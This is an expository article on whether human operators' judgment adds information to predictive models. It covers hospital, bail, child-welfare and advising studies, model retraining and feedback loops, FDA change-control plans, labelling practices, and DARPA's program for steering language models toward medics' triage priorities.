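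Within such a group, the covariance between judgments and outcomes also sets a minimum on how much the judgments could improve predictions. Using them correctly lowers the average squared error by at least four times the squared covariance, apart from a small allowance for α. For the nurse with imperfect eyesight on the new ward, the covariance is 0.043, which guarantees an improvement of at least 0.007. The Brier score actually falls by 0.010, from 0.102 to 0.092.

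Operators can also add information without an unrecorded cue. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) applies the same approach to chest X-rays. The radiologists were no more accurate than the algorithms on average, but their readings could improve predictions for a group containing nearly 30% of the patients, whom the algorithms couldn't tell apart. These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they must have got more information from the same image. A better model might learn to do the same, but no model could tell from normal vital signs that a patient looks grey.

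### When the operator's action changes the outcome

The nurse's calls were assumed to have no effect, but she makes them in the hope of preventing deterioration. Without treatment, about 29% of the patients she calls for on the new ward would deteriorate, compared with 5.8% of the others. If the doctor prevents four-fifths of the deteriorations among the patients she calls for, about 6% of each group deteriorates, and the test finds no difference between them. If the doctor prevents more than that, the patients she calls for deteriorate less often than the others, and her judgment looks worse than chance.

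Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they adapted the test to college advising in *Discretion in the Loop*. At Georgia State University, five specially trained advisers worked with students alongside software that predicted academic risk. One student told an adviser that a medical condition, which the software had no record of, made it hard to walk long distances. The adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student got good grades that term.

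The advisers logged each meeting by choosing from a list of 20 actions, such as recommending a timetable or career counselling. Schechtman and colleagues paired students with similar backgrounds, swapped the logged actions within each pair, and checked whether the real actions predicted grades or re-enrolment better than the swapped ones. They also looked for actions that predicted worse results, because an adviser may spot a student in trouble and help, but the student may still do worse than average.

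Five of the 20 actions passed. Developing a degree plan was associated with higher grades, and recommending a timetable with staying enrolled. The other three, including correcting a timetable and discussing problems with degree progress, were associated with lower grades. Schechtman and colleagues prove that one can't tell from such data alone whether advisers chose well. An action may predict lower grades because advisers used it with struggling students or because it harmed them. Students who ask about next term's timetable probably intend to come back whatever the adviser tells them.

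The advisers' written comments mention money problems, family circumstances and career plans, which makes it more believable that advisers were responding to information the software lacked. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were "potentially expertly targeted". This is the share of actions that belonged to one of the five types that passed, and it does not show how many individual actions were well chosen. They also matched students on information from enrolment, so an adviser who reacted to last term's grades would seem to have outside knowledge, although a model could easily use those grades.

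### The hotline that displayed the wrong scores

A software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County made it possible to see whether operators notice a model's mistakes. Screeners at the hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the child was in the group at highest risk of removal from home, the call also carried a label that made investigation mandatory unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. The county later discovered that the software had been entering zeros for some of the records used to calculate the score, so screeners had sometimes seen a different score from the one the model would have given with the right data.

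De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the two scores. Screeners overrode the mandatory label more often when it was wrong. They chose not to send for investigation 43% of the calls that carried it by mistake, compared with 34% of all calls that carried it.

The operators were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Of the calls showing a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher and about 30% otherwise. The investigations mostly supported their decisions, since more than half of the families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. For scores that were too high, investigation rates showed no clear difference except among the highest scores.

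The screeners investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label after the tool arrived, compared with 58% before, so they were not simply ignoring the score.

The study is good evidence that experienced staff can catch a model's errors in real work. It is weaker evidence that they use unrecorded cues, because the screeners could see the correct records in the county's database, and some of what they noticed was probably recorded there. They had also learned to make these decisions before the model's scores were introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is an open question whether people who start work after a tool is introduced would do as well.

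### Evidence that discretion loses accuracy

Overrides are common in courts too, and many look less well founded. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites work by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) on sentencing, in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from an algorithm's advice. The link with longer sentences for Black people suggests bias. But having a job might make someone less likely to reoffend, so knowing what predicts overrides isn't enough to separate bias from knowledge. That requires data on outcomes, and courts can't observe how the people they detain would have behaved if released. Three well-known studies found ways around this selective labels problem.

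*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) used the fact that bail cases in New York City reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and the police rearrest 126 of those released. A strict judge releases 700 of another 1,000, and the police rearrest 70. Because the outcomes of the lenient judge's 900 are all known, we can calculate how many rearrests would remain if the 200 whom an algorithm ranks as riskiest had been detained. If those 200 include 70 of the people who were rearrested, 56 rearrests remain among the other 700, fewer than the strict judge's 70.

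The algorithm has done better at the same release rate, and the comparison requires no guesses about what detained defendants would have done. The 100 people the lenient judge detained stay in jail, so the algorithm still benefits from anything that judge noticed about them. In a broader simulation, which does rely on estimates for detained defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce "crime" (mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail.

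Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They used differences between judges to estimate the rearrest rate if every defendant were released. With the two judges above, the rearrest rate is 10% when a judge releases 70% of defendants and 14% when a judge releases 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 16% at full release. The straight line is an assumption, but the lenient judge's figures alone put the rate between 12.6% and 22.6%, because only the 100 defendants that judge detained have unknown outcomes. Repeating the estimate for defendants with each risk score shows how the algorithm would have performed at any judge's release rate.

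In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. *Man and machine* describes a similar result. Giving a model additional information made it better at predicting the decisions of the judges who beat the algorithm and worse at predicting those of the others, which suggests that the successful judges were using that information and the rest were not. A court that banned overrides would gain accuracy on average but lose the benefit of what the better judges know.

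In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied which emergency patients doctors test for a heart attack. They checked whether the test led to treatment and whether untested patients later had heart problems or died. Doctors tested many patients whose predicted risk was low, and the tests rarely helped them. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom went on to have heart attacks or die.

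A doctor might have had a good reason not to test some of those patients, for example because they were too frail for treatment. To check, the study compared shifts on which staff tested more people with shifts on which they tested fewer, since patients don't choose their shift. High-risk patients did better when they arrived during a shift that tested more, so at least some of the decisions not to test were mistakes.

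These results are compatible with what Alur and colleagues found. Their test checks whether an operator's judgments contain any information that the recorded inputs lack, while the studies of bail and heart attacks measured whether following people's judgments leads to better results than following an algorithm. These questions can have different answers, as the example of the nurse with imperfect eyesight shows. A group of operators can also pass the swap test because of a knowledgeable minority, even if most of its members add only noise.

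### What the operator's knowledge is worth

A small p-value shows that an operator probably knows something, but not how much it matters. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, measure its value by imagining an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each signal goes with each outcome. The value of the human decisions $D^H$, for someone who already has the model's predictions $D^{AI}$, is

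$$\gamma(D^H; D^{AI}) = R(D^H \cup D^{AI}) - R(D^{AI})$$

where R is the best average result the ideal decision-maker could achieve with the information in brackets.

On the nurse's ward, a doctor's visit costs C and is worth ten times as much if the patient is about to deteriorate. Per 1,000 patients with normal vital signs on the new ward, the results are:

| Information used | Doctor's visits | Visits to patients about to deteriorate | Net value |
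|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected model | 1,000 | 115 | 150C |
| Corrected model and nurse with imperfect eyesight | 250 | 71.5 | 465C |
| Corrected model and nurse with perfect eyesight | 250 | 100 | 750C |

Her imperfect judgment is therefore worth an extra 315C, about half of what perfect eyesight would add.

The value of her judgment depends on the decision as well as on the information. On the original ward, the patients she picks out have a 12% risk, which justifies a call at the daytime threshold of 10% but not at the night-time threshold of 20%. Her judgment is just as informative at night, but it is worth nothing for this decision.

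The same measure can reveal information that people fail to use. Guo, Hartline and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake. Making better use of flickering faces as a clue could have improved people's judgments most, and the AI already used this clue well. Showing people the AI's prediction made up for only part of what they had missed.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, suggest a related check for missing inputs. If adding people's decisions to the model's inputs raises the best achievable score, the original inputs lack useful information. With many inputs, an analyst can get a perfect score by memorising the data, so they recommend grouping similar cases and confirming the result on cases set aside beforehand.

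### Keeping an override log

An organisation can run these checks only if it keeps suitable records. A list of overrides is not enough, because a pair is informative only if the operator judged its two cases differently. The log should cover every case, or a random sample, and include:

- the inputs and score exactly as the model had them at the time, and the version of the model
- the operator's own judgment, if possible from before the score appeared
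- what the operator did, and why
- any treatment that followed, and the outcome
- the operator, the place and the shift.

Saving the inputs matters because databases change. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the correct scores, but they needed the county's surviving record of the faulty scores to compare them with what screeners had seen. Asking operators for a judgment before showing them the score makes it easier to tell what they contributed, but a busy ward may not have time to do this.

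The reasons should distinguish cues about the case from circumstances such as a shortage of beds. Overrides prompted by circumstances won't predict whether the patient deteriorates, so including them will make the nurse's judgment look worse. A short list of reasons makes counting easier, while free text can capture cues nobody thought to list. The advisers at Georgia State had both, but they left comments on only about a third of their meetings. One adviser's entries were inconsistent enough that Schechtman and colleagues repeated their analysis without that adviser's students.

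The hospital should pair patients from the same ward and period, so that a difference between wards isn't mistaken for a nurse's insight. With ten suitable patients a day, the nurse's new ward would produce eight informative pairs in about two weeks, and the original ward would take about seven weeks. Comparing individual nurses would take much longer, and with enough nurses, a few would seem unusually skilled by chance. Sometimes outcomes are missing for one choice, as when a hotline doesn't investigate a call. The organisation can then compare stricter and more lenient screeners, provided that calls go to whoever is free.

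When operators' judgments predict outcomes within matched pairs and the operators keep giving the same reason, the organisation should look for a missing input, starting with its own records. At the hotline, the correct information was already in the database, and a bleeding patient's medicines may be in a file that the score doesn't use. If operators repeatedly mention greyness in the log and no file contains it, the hospital would have to start collecting that information.

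If there is no sign after several hundred patients that the nurse's judgment predicts anything, she may be responding to noise or bias. But the doctor may also be preventing most of what she foresees. The hospital can investigate this by checking what happened when she was worried about a patient and no doctor could come in time.

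## Does retraining close the gap?

Retraining can make a model's predictions right on average for a new ward, but it can't supply a cue that is missing from the inputs. Recalibration takes the least work because it only adjusts the model's output. Refitting on recent data takes more, as does fine-tuning, in which a hospital continues training an outside model on local records. Some researchers have tried to avoid repeated updates by training models to withstand shifts in the data from the start. All of these methods depend on records, and when staff act on a model's predictions, they change the records that will be used to train the next model.

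### Recalibration and refitting

Recalibration usually works on the log-odds of the old prediction p:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p′ is the new prediction, and the hospital estimates a and b from recent patients whose outcomes it knows. If b stays at 1, changing a multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. On the nurse's new ward, a = 1.16 multiplies the odds by 3.2, which raises a prediction of 3.9% to 11.5%.

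But recalibration applies the same correction to everyone. An old prediction of 30% for a patient with abnormal vital signs would rise to 58%, even if 30% was still right for such patients. Recalibration also leaves patients in the same order of risk (as long as b is positive), so it can't improve the AUROC.

Refitting re-estimates the whole model from recent cases, using the same inputs. It can raise the predicted risk for patients with normal vital signs without changing it for the others, but it needs more data. On the new ward, 73 outcomes were enough to detect that the rate had risen, but an estimate of 11.5% based on them would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Seven weeks of outcomes, about 500, would reduce that to 3 points. Refitting a model with dozens of inputs means estimating far more than one rate. Kelly and colleagues mention statistical procedures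 that help a hospital choose between recalibration and full retraining.

How much refitting helps depends on the task. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator, four hours after admission. They trained models on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later ones. The largest drop in AUROC was for sepsis, at 0.090. They also worked out what would happen to 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if staff acted on any predicted risk above 10%:

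| Years of training data | Sepsis cases missed (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

With six more years of training records, the model caught two more cases and raised three fewer false alarms. The model trained on 2017–2019 data raised the fewest false alarms, but a hospital could not have had it at the time because its training and test patients were admitted in the same years.

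Models don't always need frequent retraining. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a study that followed four models for two and a half years and found that they could remain effective for more than a year after training.

### How much error refitting removes

On the nurse's new ward, refitting moves the prediction from 3.9% to 11.5% for every patient with normal vital signs. The old model's Brier score there, calculated earlier as 0.108, splits into three parts:

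$$\underbrace{(0.115-0.039)^2}_{\text{wrong average: }0.0058} + \underbrace{0.25\times0.75\times(0.40-0.02)^2}_{\text{missing cue: }0.0271} + \underbrace{0.25\times0.40\times0.60+0.75\times0.02\times0.98}_{\text{chance: }0.0747} \approx 0.1076$$

The last part, 0.0747, is the score of a judge who uses the cue correctly. Even that judge can't know which of the grey patients will deteriorate.

Refitting removes only the error from the wrong average, so the score falls from 0.1076 to 0.1018. The old model's excess error, compared with the judge's, was 0.0329. Refitting therefore removes about 18% of it:

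$$\frac{0.1076-0.1018}{0.1076-0.0747} \approx 0.18$$

The 18% depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If 60% of these patients looked grey instead of 25%, the true rate would be 24.8%, and refitting would remove 56% of the excess error. On the original ward it would remove none, because the average there is already right.

The limit doesn't depend on those numbers. A model must give the same prediction to patients with the same inputs, so refitting can't remove the error caused by the missing cue, whatever the size of the new data set or the type of model. The error disappears only if greyness makes no difference to risk, or if all the patients look grey or none do. If greyness were correlated with the vital signs, a refitted model could recover part of the missing information.

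Even the nurse with imperfect eyesight, whose judgment lowers the score by a further 0.010, contributes more than the 0.006 gained by refitting.

### Fine-tuning at a new hospital

A hospital with few records of its own can start from a model trained on records from elsewhere. In recent years this has often been a foundation model, a large network that learns general patterns from many records before anyone adapts it to a task. One kind takes the codes for a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures in date order and learns to predict the next day's codes, so nobody has to label outcomes at this stage. Developers then use its summary of each patient as the input to a small model for each task.

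Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, tested this approach at Stanford. They built models from the records of 2009–2012 and followed their accuracy until 2021. On tasks where accuracy fell over time, the AUROC of models built on the foundation model fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for ordinary models based on counts of codes. For predicting readmission within 30 days, however, the foundation model's AUROC fell by more, 7.3% against 4.4%. Its calibration was also sometimes worse. A better AUROC would help little on the nurse's new ward, where the immediate problem is that the average risk is wrong.

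Moving to another hospital is a harder test. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, took a model trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients to a children's hospital in Toronto and to the Boston hospital. They compared it with models that each hospital could train from scratch by a standard method, gradient boosting. The average AUROCs over eight tasks were:

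| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, with only the small task models trained locally | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model after further training on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

The Stanford model's advantage without further training could have been due to chance, but its advantage after further training was statistically significant. After that training, 128 labelled patients per task were enough to match gradient boosting trained on all the local data. This would help most with rare outcomes such as low blood sodium, one of the eight outcomes, which occurred in only 92 of the 37,960 Toronto admissions. The local model was still better at predicting long stays in both places.

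The Stanford model performed well even though it couldn't process many of the local codes. In Toronto, it processed about half as many coded events as a foundation model trained there. An outside model can therefore miss cues in the hospital's records.

Other evidence on foundation models is mixed. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports that a model trained only on Taiwanese insurance records did better on American tasks than one with no prior training. But *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) states that such models routinely lose a lot of accuracy when they move between institutions. These findings can be reconciled, because the good results in Toronto and Boston came after local training of at least the final step. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models* adds that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody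 has systematically studied how similar two sites' patients must be before fine-tuning works better than training from scratch.

*CardioMeta* (2026) examines a larger shift, from an American population survey to the Boston hospital's records. Its model of diabetes, hypertension and heart disease lost much of its accuracy on the hospital data. Limited fine-tuning recovered a good part of the loss, but accuracy remained below what the full model reached on the survey. The hospital's patients were sicker, and the outcomes were defined differently. The survey used standardised measurements, while the hospital labels came from staff documentation, which is only a proxy for the disease.

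None of this brings greyness into the data, although a foundation model may pick up orders that reflect a nurse's worry.

### Training a model to withstand shifts

Instead of updating a model after every change, developers can try to find patterns that hold everywhere. This is called domain generalisation when the developers have no data from the new setting, and unsupervised domain adaptation when they have its inputs but not its outcomes. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues tried several methods on the Boston records, treating each group of years as a separate setting:

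- Invariant risk minimisation looks for a summary of the patient from which the same prediction rule works best in every period.
- Distribution matching makes the summaries from different periods hard to tell apart. In the adversarial version, a second network tries to guess the period, and the first network learns to defeat it.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation gives more weight to whichever period has the largest errors.

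They trained these models on data from 2008–2016 and compared them with ordinary models trained on the same data. Some of these models did slightly better than the ordinary ones, and others did slightly worse. For the 100 patients in the sepsis example, the model trained adversarially with unlabelled data from 1,500 patients from 2017–2019 missed the same three cases as the ordinary model and raised one fewer false alarm.

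The nurse's wards show why such methods can fail. The vital signs look the same on both wards, so there is nothing to match. A single rule that ignores the ward must make the same prediction for all patients with normal vital signs. If it learns from equal numbers of these patients from each ward, it will predict 7.7%, which is too high for the original ward and too low for the new one.

Later results are somewhat better. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) trained models on hospitals in the American Northeast and South and tested them in the West and Midwest. In a separate data set, it trained models on patients up to 2021 and tested them on later ones. Methods that learned shared features improved on ordinary training, though the simplest ones gained very little. Letting a model learn from its own guesses about the new patients also helped,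 but less reliably.

Reweighting, which worked well for the employment model trained on too many young people, has been less effective on medical codes. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) studied insurance claims from before and after October 2015, when American health care switched to a new system of diagnosis codes. Accuracy dropped quickly after the switch. The researchers reweighted the older records to resemble the first three months of new ones, and also trained the model to represent old and new patients similarly. One model's accuracy at predicting heart failure 90 days ahead rose from 62.5% to 63.4%, where guessing would score 50%. The other models they tested improved by similarly small amounts.

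### Updating when the data change

A hospital also has to decide when to retrain. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues studied this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), using the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020. They updated the model when a two-sample test on its outputs gave a significant result.

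Updates triggered this way worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The best settings were 1,000 hospital stays per test, a strict threshold (p below 0.01), and training data from the previous 60 days. Training for longer made the model worse, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from older data as it adapts to new data.

Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it alone. The model's AUROC for different groups of patients was between 0.75 and 0.87, so a gain of 0.44 would probably mean that the model without updates had become worse than chance. Updating may well have helped, but a gain this large is hard to believe. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best settings using the same period for which they report the gain, which would make updating look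 better than it would be in a new period.

Their comparison of hospitals is more informative. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by about 0.04 on average. But fine-tuning a model on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals made it steadily worse at the academic ones. The best model for one hospital was trained without data from another whose patients were very different. If a company keeps one model for all its customers, the same update could therefore make it better for some hospitals and worse for others.

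Subasri and colleagues based their trigger on outputs because outcomes such as death take time to collect. The outputs don't change in the nurse's new ward, so that case would need a trigger based on outcomes, or a rule that any move to a new ward requires a check.

### When warnings change the records

When a warning leads to treatment that works, the warning can look like a mistake in the records. This complicates monitoring, and retraining on those records passes the error on to the next model.

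Suppose that staff on the nurse's new ward call a doctor only when the model predicts a risk above 10%, and that a doctor's visit prevents 60% of deteriorations. Every three months, the hospital refits the model on the previous three months of records. For each 1,000 patients with normal vital signs:

| Quarter | Predicted risk | Doctor's visits | Deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 0 | 115 |
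| 2 | 11.5% | 1,000 | 46 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 0 | 115 |
| 4 | 11.5% | 1,000 | 46 |

In the second quarter the warnings work, so the refitted model rates these patients as low-risk and the warnings stop. The 4.6% is a correct estimate of the risk for patients whom a doctor visits. But to decide whether to call a doctor, staff need to know the risk if no doctor comes, which is still 11.5%. Keeping all the ward's past records in the training data doesn't solve the problem, and in this example it would make things worse, because the predictions would stay below 10% for three quarters before the warnings returned.

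*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a feedback loop in which clinicians change their decisions because of an imperfect model, which changes how often the outcome occurs in future data and can make the model worse over time.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the use of models that predict death and acute kidney injury in intensive care, with data from 130,000 patients in two large hospital systems. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports that retraining could help at first and then make a model worse, because successful treatment disrupts the link between patients' records and their outcomes.

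The problem can also affect models that nobody has built yet. If a sepsis warning leads to treatment that prevents a death, the records show a patient with signs of sepsis who survived. A model later trained on those records to predict death will underestimate how dangerous the signs are. Hospitals that use many models may therefore have few records that no model has affected. These results come from simulations, and the size of the effect in a real hospital will depend on how often staff follow the warnings and how well the treatment works.

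In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track the patients whose care a model has influenced. This is a necessary first step, but hospitals must still decide what to do with those patients' records. Michigan's article suggests that the records may be unsuitable for training new models, but leaving them out can introduce a different error. Suppose the model warns about all 1,000 patients, but staff call a doctor only for the 250 who look grey. If the hospital then excludes those 250 from the training data, the remaining 750 have a risk of 2%, and the refitted model will predict 2% for grey patients too.

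The hospital could instead keep all the records and add the doctor's visit to the model as an input, so that the model can estimate each patient's risk if no doctor visits. This works only if visited and unvisited patients with the same recorded inputs are otherwise alike. They aren't if the nurse decides whom the doctor sees, because she uses a cue that isn't in the records.

A more reliable method is to withhold the warning for some patients chosen at random. If the hospital did this for 100 of the 1,000 patients, and staff relied entirely on the warnings, about 11 or 12 of the 100 would deteriorate, which would reveal the true rate. But a doctor could have prevented about seven of those deteriorations. Few hospitals would accept that harm for a dangerous illness, though withholding warnings might be reasonable when nobody yet knows whether they help.

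### What manufacturers can update without a new review

Regulation also affects how often a model changes. Subasri and colleagues say it isn't clearly defined which parts of a continually learning system may change after authorisation. In the United States, the FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

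A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the agreed procedure. A plan might cover retraining on new data to improve accuracy, or accepting the same type of signal from another company's equipment. It can allow one update for all users or separate adjustments for each hospital. The device must keep its intended use, and a significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

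If the nurse's model were a regulated device, a plan could allow the hospital's supplier to update it so that the prediction rises from 3.9% to 11.5%. The supplier would have to foresee the need for local adjustments and specify in advance the data to use and the tests the new version must pass. Those tests would also have to account for patients whose care the model has influenced. Otherwise the version that predicts 4.6% could pass, because it would match the latest records almost perfectly.

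## Can operators' judgment itself be put into the training data?

Instead of retraining a model on what happened to patients, a hospital could train it on what the nurse decided. Suppose the hospital trains a model to predict, from vital signs, whether the nurse with imperfect eyesight would call a doctor. On the new ward she calls for 250 of every 1,000 patients with normal vital signs, so the model learns a 25% chance of a call for each of them. If the software then does what she would most likely have done, it won't call a doctor for any of these patients. This happens because the training data includes her decisions but not the greyness that prompted them.

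An operator's judgment is more useful as training data when the model has the same information as the operator and the question is what to do with it. The case of the naked soldier is one example, because the only possible label is somebody's judgment. The quality of that label depends on whom the developers ask and how they word the question.

### Describing a feature and judging a violation

Suppose a school bans short skirts. Developers could ask people whether the skirt in each photograph is short and let software apply the ban, or they could ask whether the outfit breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two methods give different answers, although logically they should give the same ones.

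The researchers wrote four rules, covering clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features. For example, a dog broke the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. One group of online workers reported which features they saw in each item, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any of the three. Another group read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and twenty people in each group labelled each item.

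People who only described features gave labels indicating a violation more often than people who judged whether the rule was broken. The average share of such labels was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and up to 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of comments.

Context explains little of this. A third group was told what the labels were about before describing features, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, and its answers still differed from those of the people who judged violations. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, might do harm.

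The difference carried over to models. Those trained on descriptions were less accurate at predicting people's direct judgments and predicted violations too often. Accuracy fell by as much as it would from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For the online comments, switching to direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

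The labellers were not trained operators. The researchers also picked items in which a banned feature was arguably present, so a random sample would probably show smaller differences. But Balagopalan and colleagues found that developers have used descriptive labels for systems that enforce rules, such as software that checks clothing on construction sites and software that supervises online exams. They suspect that the practice is standard, though developers disclose too little to confirm it.

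If the benefit of the doubt is the right explanation, the error could go the other way on a hospital ward, where a missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary call. Suppose the nurse sees a patient in poor light and thinks there is a 30% chance that he is grey. If a researcher asks whether he looks grey, she says no. But his risk of deteriorating is

$$0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.70 \times 0.02 = 0.134$$

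This is above the ward's 10% threshold, so she would call a doctor. A developer who collected her answers about colour and added the rule "call if grey" would build a system that calls less readily than she does.

Asking her for the decision itself has a drawback too. At night the threshold is 20%, so she wouldn't call for this patient. Her daytime decisions would therefore be misleading labels for a model used at night, unless the developers also recorded the shift.

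### How In the Moment measures a medic's priorities

The most direct attempt to build operators' judgment into software concerns battlefield triage, deciding which casualties to treat first. With *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, called for systems that could make these decisions without human supervision. Experienced medics often disagree about hard cases, and DARPA assumed that these cases have no right answer to test a system against. It therefore asked researchers to measure how trusted medics decide and to build software that decides the same way.

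The call sets out a procedure, though it lets research teams propose their own versions:

1. Medics work through scenarios and answer questions called probes, most of which force a choice between a few actions.
2. Researchers convert each medic's answers into scores on attributes, such as willingness to take risks.
3. The software answers probes as well and receives scores on the same attributes.
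4. An alignment score, usually between 0 and 1, measures how close the software's attributes are to those of a medic or a group of medics.

DARPA expected the evaluators' reference group to have only three to five medics, who did not have to agree. In the first phase, the software's score had to fall within the largest cluster of medics' scores. In the second, the software had to match one individual.

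The program's evaluators later worked with four attributes. Merit focus is how much a medic favours patients who were not to blame for what happened, and affiliation focus is how much a medic favours patients from the medic's own unit. The other two are concern for personal safety and the tendency to search for more casualties instead of staying with the current one. Unlike greyness, these attributes belong to the medic and describe what the medic would do with information that everyone has.

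### Steering a language model to match

The software is built on large language models, which generate text in response to written instructions. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) steered several of these models without retraining them. They added to the model's instructions a description of a decision-maker who is high or low in some attribute, such as fairness. The medic's priorities therefore reached the model through its instructions, not its training data.

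*ALIGN* (2025) illustrates the effect with a thief who has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. Without steering, the model treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When instructed to weigh moral desert heavily, it treated the other person first. A hospital might want to correct that preference in a medic rather than copy it.

Hu and colleagues also found a way to strengthen the steering. They asked the model the same question five times with instructions for the wanted attribute and five times with instructions for its opposite. For each answer option, they then subtracted the second count from the first. Suppose a model tends to choose option A. Under the wanted instructions it picks A three times and B twice, so a simple majority would favour A. Under the opposite instructions it picks A all five times. After subtraction, A has −2 and B has +2, so the system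 chooses B, the option that the wanted instructions made more likely.

They tested this on 62 written scenarios covering six attributes. The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, chose the option that matched the target this often:

| Method | Target high in the attribute | Target low in the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Description in the instructions | 79.6% | 76.1% |
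| Description and subtraction | 83.0% | 86.4% |

Repeating the question without subtracting the opposite answers brought no improvement, and steering failed on one of the four models. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and meant the labels on the options to be obvious. The results therefore show that a model can recognise which option a cautious or fair-minded person would choose, but not that it would agree with a real medic when the labels are unclear.

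Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, separated the scoring of options from the choice between them. The model scores each option on each attribute from 0 to 1, using a few scored examples as a guide. Ordinary arithmetic then picks the option closest to the target. Suppose a medic scores 0.3 on merit focus and 0.8 on affiliation focus. Option A is to treat a soldier from the medic's own unit who caused the accident, with scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Option B is to treat a blameless stranger, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The distances are

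$$d_A = \sqrt{(0.1-0.3)^2 + (0.9-0.8)^2} \approx 0.22 \qquad d_B = \sqrt{(0.9-0.3)^2 + (0.1-0.8)^2} \approx 0.92$$

so the system treats the soldier. Anyone can inspect the scores behind the choice, and matching another medic requires only a new target. Adams and colleagues report that this method outperformed several others, but they tested it on moral questions from the internet and on ratings of chatbot replies, not on triage.

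Newer models don't always follow such instructions exactly. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on 1,248 variants of emergency triage cases. It compared each model's decisions with the model's own risk estimates to infer how heavily the model weighed a missed emergency against a false alarm. The nurse's 10% threshold, for example, implies that a missed deterioration is nine times as bad as an unnecessary call. Without instructions, the weights varied substantially between models, in ways clinicians could not easily anticipate. When the researchers asked for different weights, the Claude models all moved in the right direction but generally not far enough. More capable models tended to be easier to steer.

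### Do medics trust software that decides as they do?

Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the software. In its call, DARPA proposed measuring this with a blind test. Triage professionals would read sets of decisions and say which decision-maker they would rather delegate to, without knowing whether each set came from software matched to the trusted medics, unmatched software or an experienced human.

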